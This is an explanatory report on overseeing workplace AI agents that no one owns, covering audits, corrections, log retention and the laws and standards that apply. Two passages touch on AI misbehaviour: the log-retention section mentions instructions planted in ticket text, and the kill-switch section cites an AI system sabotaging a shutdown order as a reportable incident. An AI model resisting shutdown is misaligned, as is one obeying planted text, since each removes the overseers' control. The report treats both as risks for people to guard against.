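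Either audit should also take place after the model changes, a source system changes or a new owner takes over, because reports that were correct are most likely to become wrong at these times.

Under this schedule, in the company with 400 agents, 40 high-risk agents would need 160 accuracy audits a year and 160 medium-risk agents would need another 160. At five hours each, the audits would take 1,600 hours, close to one person's full-time job. The company can reduce this work by having fixed queries calculate the figures. An auditor can then read each query once, confirm later that nobody has changed it, and sample only the text that the model writes.

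### Correcting past reports

An audit is of little use if no one acts on its findings, so the company should decide in advance what action each kind of finding requires.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| One wrong figure that nobody used | A correction in the next report |
| A wrong figure that affected a forecast or decision | A notice to everyone who received it, and a direct message to the people who used it |
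| The same figure wrong in several reports | Reports go only to the owner until he fixes the cause, then a notice covering every affected issue |
| Private data sent to the wrong people, or actions the instructions don't allow | An emergency stop |
| A run with no record of what the agent read or sent | An investigation, with a high-risk agent paused until it ends |

A correction notice should identify the affected reports, explain the cause and give the right figures. For the Monday report, it might say that the urgent-ticket counts from 18 May to 28 December left out priority 2 tickets, and that the correct count for 18 May was 92, not 40. If the company has no saved data for some weeks, it should say in the notice that it can't correct those figures.

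The owner should use the mail server's records to send the notice to the people who received the original reports, because the current distribution list may leave out someone who has changed jobs. He should also add a correction to the old posts in the chat channel, where a new manager may find them. If he replaced the old reports without comment, anyone who had copied a figure would not know why it no longer matched.

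The agent's memory may need correcting too. Otherwise, in its first report after the fix, the agent could compare a correct count of about 90 with the count of about 40 in its memory and wrongly report that urgent tickets have more than doubled.

### The cost and privacy of detailed logs

Surapani and colleagues warn that a complete log is an attractive target because it may contain personal data and details of the agent's credentials. If the Monday agent copies customers' card numbers into a report, the logs may contain those numbers too, and withdrawing the 40 emails won't remove them from the logs. Logs can also reveal what employees typed to an agent, which they may reasonably not want their employer to read.

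The company can keep less data and still check the report. To verify a ticket count, an auditor needs each ticket's number, label and opening date, but not the customer's name or message. At 400 tickets a week, that is 20,800 rows a year, which fits in an ordinary spreadsheet. Surapani and colleagues suggest redacting sensitive inputs, restricting who may read the log and for what purpose, and keeping full records only for high-risk actions. For the canteen agent, the company might need to keep only its run times, instructions and posted menus.

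Redacting message text also removes any instructions planted in it. A reasonable compromise is to keep the full text for 90 days where only the security team can read it, and the reduced record for two years, unless the law requires something else. In January, an auditor checking accuracy could still recount the urgent tickets from May, but the company could no longer investigate whether any of them had contained planted instructions.

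## What laws and standards require of the organisation

Some laws set a minimum time for which a company must keep its logs, and some also require a responsible person or a way to stop the software. But most of these duties cover only certain uses of AI or certain companies, and an internal weekly report often falls outside them. As of December 2026, none of the laws and bills described here would make an ordinary company give every AI agent an owner and an end date.

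### The EU AI Act and high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act distinguishes between providers, which develop AI systems and supply them or put them to use under their own name, and deployers, which use them at work. The analyst's employer is at least a deployer. The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. For software that isn't part of a regulated product, the risk class depends mainly on its use. The law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, lists high-risk fields including biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. A weekly summary of ticket counts and sales doesn't fall into any of these fields.

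Under Article 26, a deployer of a high-risk system must:

- assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
- follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works;
- suspend its use, and inform the provider and the authorities, if there is reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights;
- keep the logs the system generates, as far as the deployer controls them, for at least six months.

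The oversight duty comes close to requiring an owner for each high-risk agent. A company would no longer meet it if the only person assigned to the agent left and nobody replaced them. A company that relies on OpenAI's 30-day logs and doesn't export them could also breach the log duty.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them, partly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the fields listed above, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Guidance from before the change, including Kurtz and Krawiecka's paper of April 2026, gives the old date.

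A system already in use when the duties start may be exempt from them until its design changes significantly. An agent that nobody maintains could therefore stay exempt for longer than one whose owner keeps improving it. It is unclear how this would apply to an agent whose platform vendor regularly replaces the model.

One duty already applies to the Monday report, because providers and deployers of any AI system, whatever its risk, must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. The European Union weakened this duty in 2026, so companies no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. Training the new owner to check the report would help the company comply, but the duty doesn't require the report to have an owner.

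### When a report on tickets becomes a report on staff

Adding one sentence to an agent's instructions could make the agent high-risk, because the high-risk list includes systems intended to monitor and evaluate people's performance at work. For example, the head of support might ask for the Monday report to include a line with each employee's number of tickets closed and average reply time.

The Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, and profiling includes automated evaluation of someone's performance at work. A report that ranks support staff by speed would probably count as profiling. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database.

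If the agent is high-risk, the employer must tell the affected workers and their representatives before using it. The employer may also become a provider under Article 25, which applies when a company changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk. A provider's duties include risk management, technical documentation and an assessment of whether the system meets the Act's requirements. A vendor that sells a general tool for building agents hasn't sold a staff-monitoring system, so these duties could fall on the company whose manager wrote the extra sentence. The amended Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 25 and 26, which may settle some of these cases.

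### Data protection

The GDPR, the EU's general data-protection law, applies to many more of these agents and remains in force after the changes to the AI Act. It covers any organisation that processes personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. The Monday report contains only totals, but the agent still processes personal data because it reads tickets with customers' names and messages to produce them.

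The GDPR holds the company responsible as the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, but doesn't require an owner for each agent. The company must have a specific purpose for using the data, use no more than that purpose needs, and be able to demonstrate both. It will have difficulty demonstrating either if nobody there can explain why an agent reads customers' tickets every week. Of the binding rules described here, these come closest to requiring a company to retire an orphaned report.

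The GDPR also requires companies to keep records of their processing of personal data, with some exceptions for smaller ones. The records list the purposes, the categories of people and data, the categories of recipients and, where possible, the planned deletion dates. A company could keep much of this in the agent registry. The GDPR doesn't set a general retention period for an agent's logs, but the logs may contain personal data, so the company also needs a reason to keep them.

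If the agent emails customers' card numbers to 40 colleagues who shouldn't see them, the company may have to notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. It needn't do so if the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the company becomes aware when a reader notices the card numbers at 07:10 on Monday, the deadline is 07:10 on Thursday, even if the agent's owner is on holiday. In 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the limit to 96 hours and requiring notification only for high-risk breaches, so companies should check which version applies.

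### Bills in the United States

In July 2026 two members of the House of Representatives, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced a bill to require shutdown controls for powerful AI systems. The U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover a company only if it:

- operates an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, or a product that incorporates one;
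- offers that technology to outside customers;
- earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates.

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes the duty as applying to developers of the most powerful systems. The bill's text is a little broader, because it could also cover a large software company that sells a product built on another company's model. It wouldn't cover the analyst's employer, which doesn't sell the Monday report. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions every year, so the thresholds could change.

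A covered company would have to be able to stop its model from producing output, cut off users, suspend individual accounts and shut the system down. It would have 15 days to report certain serious incidents to the department, such as an AI system sabotaging an order to shut it down. After such an incident the department could order a shutdown. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for breaking the emergency rules.

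These duties differ from those needed to control a forgotten report. An AI developer can stop a model for all its customers, but it usually can't tell which customers' agents still have owners. Under the bill, it would suspend an individual account that posed a risk of a serious incident or of breaking the law or the terms of service, but an agent that miscounts urgent tickets might pose none of these risks.

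The bill could still stop the Monday report if the department ordered the developer of the agent's model to shut that model down. Every other agent using the model would stop too. The developer would have to notify users as far as practicable.

Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted to pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. If it doesn't pass by then, a member will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

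The related Senate bill, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, would also require developers of advanced AI to build in a kill switch, but Kennedy says the companies, not the government, would decide when to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, and Rand Paul objected, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The objection blocked this faster procedure but didn't defeat the bill.

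A third proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, comes closer to addressing orphaned agents. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced it on 9 September but hadn't formally introduced it when WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) appeared a week later. The bill would ask the standards agency NIST to write guidelines on how organisations should track their agents, verify who built them, monitor what they do and decide whether it is acceptable. An organisation that followed such guidelines would probably have found the Monday report. WLRN's summary doesn't mention a duty to name an owner or penalties for ignoring the guidelines.

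Democrats will control both houses of the new Congress, but the scope and timing of any AI law are uncertain because the president is a Republican, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the states may act faster.

### Banks and financial reporting

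In 2011 two US bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. They asked banks to keep an inventory of models in use, in development or recently retired, with the names of the people responsible for developing and checking them. A model here is a quantitative method that turns data into estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default. Because the 2011 text predates AI agents, a bank should ask its supervisor which guidance now applies and whether it covers them.

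In its 2023 statement SS1/23, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority also expects certain banks to keep a model inventory and to make a senior manager responsible for their overall handling of model risk. That manager might not know about a particular agent, so the bank would still need someone to look after it.

The Monday report probably wouldn't be a model under the 2011 guidance, because a count of support tickets isn't an estimate. An agent that forecast loan losses every week might be one. The inventory could then omit the simple reports that feed the forecast, even though an error in any of them could make the forecast wrong.

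The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also requires the management of companies listed on US stock exchanges to assess each year whether the company's controls over financial reporting work. If the company uses the finance team's forecast only to plan staffing, the figure copied from the Monday report is probably outside these rules. If the forecast helps determine how much money to set aside for refunds in the published accounts, the company needs a control that would catch a material error. The law doesn't require an owner for the agent, but the finance team would need someone who could show how the company checks the figure.

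### Voluntary standards

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) covers more of the work of controlling agents than any of the laws above. It recommends an inventory of AI systems, documented roles and a process for retiring systems safely. It also recommends assigning responsibility for deactivating systems whose results are inconsistent with their intended use. The framework is voluntary. It wasn't written specifically for agents, so it doesn't cover practical questions such as whose login an agent should use.

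NIST's cybersecurity centre started a project in 2026 on the identity and authorisation of software and AI agents, according to Kurtz and Krawiecka. They take it as a sign that US standards are coming, but a company can't yet cite the project as a standard it meets.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, is also voluntary. It advises organisations to limit what agents can access, allocate responsibility among the people involved and choose points at which a person must approve an action. It warns that people may trust a system too much because it has worked well before. Retiring agents is not one of the framework's four main themes.

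ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets it. The standard requires the organisation to assign responsibilities and carry out internal audits, and its list of controls includes event logs. The organisation chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers and can leave out controls if it justifies each omission. A customer should therefore ask whether the certificate covers agents that employees build for themselves.

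A contract can make a voluntary standard binding. If an organisation promises a customer that it will follow ISO/IEC 42001, it may break the contract by leaving an agent in the certified part of its business with no one responsible for it.

### Whether agents need their own rules

One view is that existing law already makes companies answerable for what their AI agents do. The UK government's 2023 white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* took a version of this position, relying at first on existing regulators rather than a new AI law. An employer can't avoid liability for a misleading report by pointing out that the employee who sent it has left, and there is no obvious reason to be more lenient when an agent sent it.

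*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) advocates a new system, but it also provides some of the best support for this view. It cites a 2024 Canadian case in which a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. It also argues, from Australian, British and US law, that directors must take reasonable steps to inform themselves about their companies. On that reading, directors ought to have known about harm from an agent that nobody approved, even if they didn't.

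But Blycha and colleagues think liability after the fact isn't enough. Technical records can show that an agent exists and had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it that authority. Courts answer these questions slowly, and after the harm has happened. Blycha and colleagues therefore want each agent registered to an identified legal person, either an individual or an organisation. Software would check that the agent stays within its legal limits as it acts, and organisations would admit only registered agents.

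This proposal is most useful when agents from several companies deal with each other and nobody can tell whose agent caused a loss. It would help less with the Monday report, because the employer is responsible for it before and after March. An entry that named only the employer would not change when the analyst left, while one that named her would immediately be out of date. The law would also have to require someone to update or renew the entry.

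Kurtz and Krawiecka have a different objection to existing rules. They argue that many legislators don't understand how organisations manage logins and permissions, so new AI laws don't specify which tools an agent may use or what data it may read for a task. This criticism is partly true of the AI Act, which requires a competent person to oversee a high-risk system. Article 26 doesn't address whether the system still uses a former employee's login. More detailed rules would go out of date, because products change faster than laws. Microsoft, for example, has changed how its agents log in more than once in 2026.

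The proposed shutdown duties have critics too. Paul told the Senate that a broad mandate could cover search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into prescription analysis. He proposed that a committee study the risks first. Jason Rebholz, whose company Evoke Security sells tools for monitoring agents, told IT Brew that a universal switch is nearly impossible to build today and that companies should control their own agents. Neither argued existing rules are enough, and a company can follow Rebholz's advice whether or not Congress acts.

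The case for relying on existing law is weakest when an error in an internal report causes no visible loss to anyone outside the organisation. A customer who gets bad advice from a chatbot can sue, but a manager who understaffs the support desk because of a wrong ticket count probably won't sue her own employer, and may never learn that the count was wrong. A legal duty to keep an inventory of agents and renew each one would address this directly. It would also require paperwork for even an agent that sends out the canteen menu, so a legislator would have to decide which agents justify the paperwork.

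### The Monday report under each instrument

The table assumes that the company operates in the EU, because otherwise the AI Act and the GDPR might not apply.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Does it reach the Monday report? | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: high-risk duties | Law, but not yet applicable | Not unless the report evaluates staff | Human oversight, suspension and logs |
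| AI Act: AI literacy | Binding | Yes | Support for staff's AI literacy, but no owner, stop or log |
| GDPR | Binding | Yes, because the agent reads customers' tickets | A documented purpose, but no named owner |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in committee | No | A way for large AI companies to shut down their systems |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Binding on US-listed companies | Only if a figure affects the published accounts | Working controls over financial reporting |
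| Bank model guidance | Varies by supervisor | Probably not, even at a bank | An inventory and responsible people |
| NIST framework | Voluntary | If the company adopts it | An inventory, assigned roles, deactivation and retirement |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary | If the company adopts it | Allocated responsibility and human approval |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary | If the certificate covers it | Assigned responsibilities, audits and usually event logs |

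In April, when nobody owns the report, the company's most immediate legal risk is under the GDPR, because it may be unable to explain why the agent still reads customers' messages. It isn't breaching the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The head of support can reduce the GDPR risk by confirming the purpose in writing, and the owner can reduce it further by giving the agent only each ticket's number, label and opening date.

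The answers in the table would change if the report began to rank employees or supply figures for the published accounts. The registry entry should therefore include a short legal note, such as "reads customer data, doesn't evaluate staff, isn't used in the accounts". The owner should check this note at each renewal and before changing the instructions. If the head of support asks for figures on each employee, he should get legal advice before the next report goes out.
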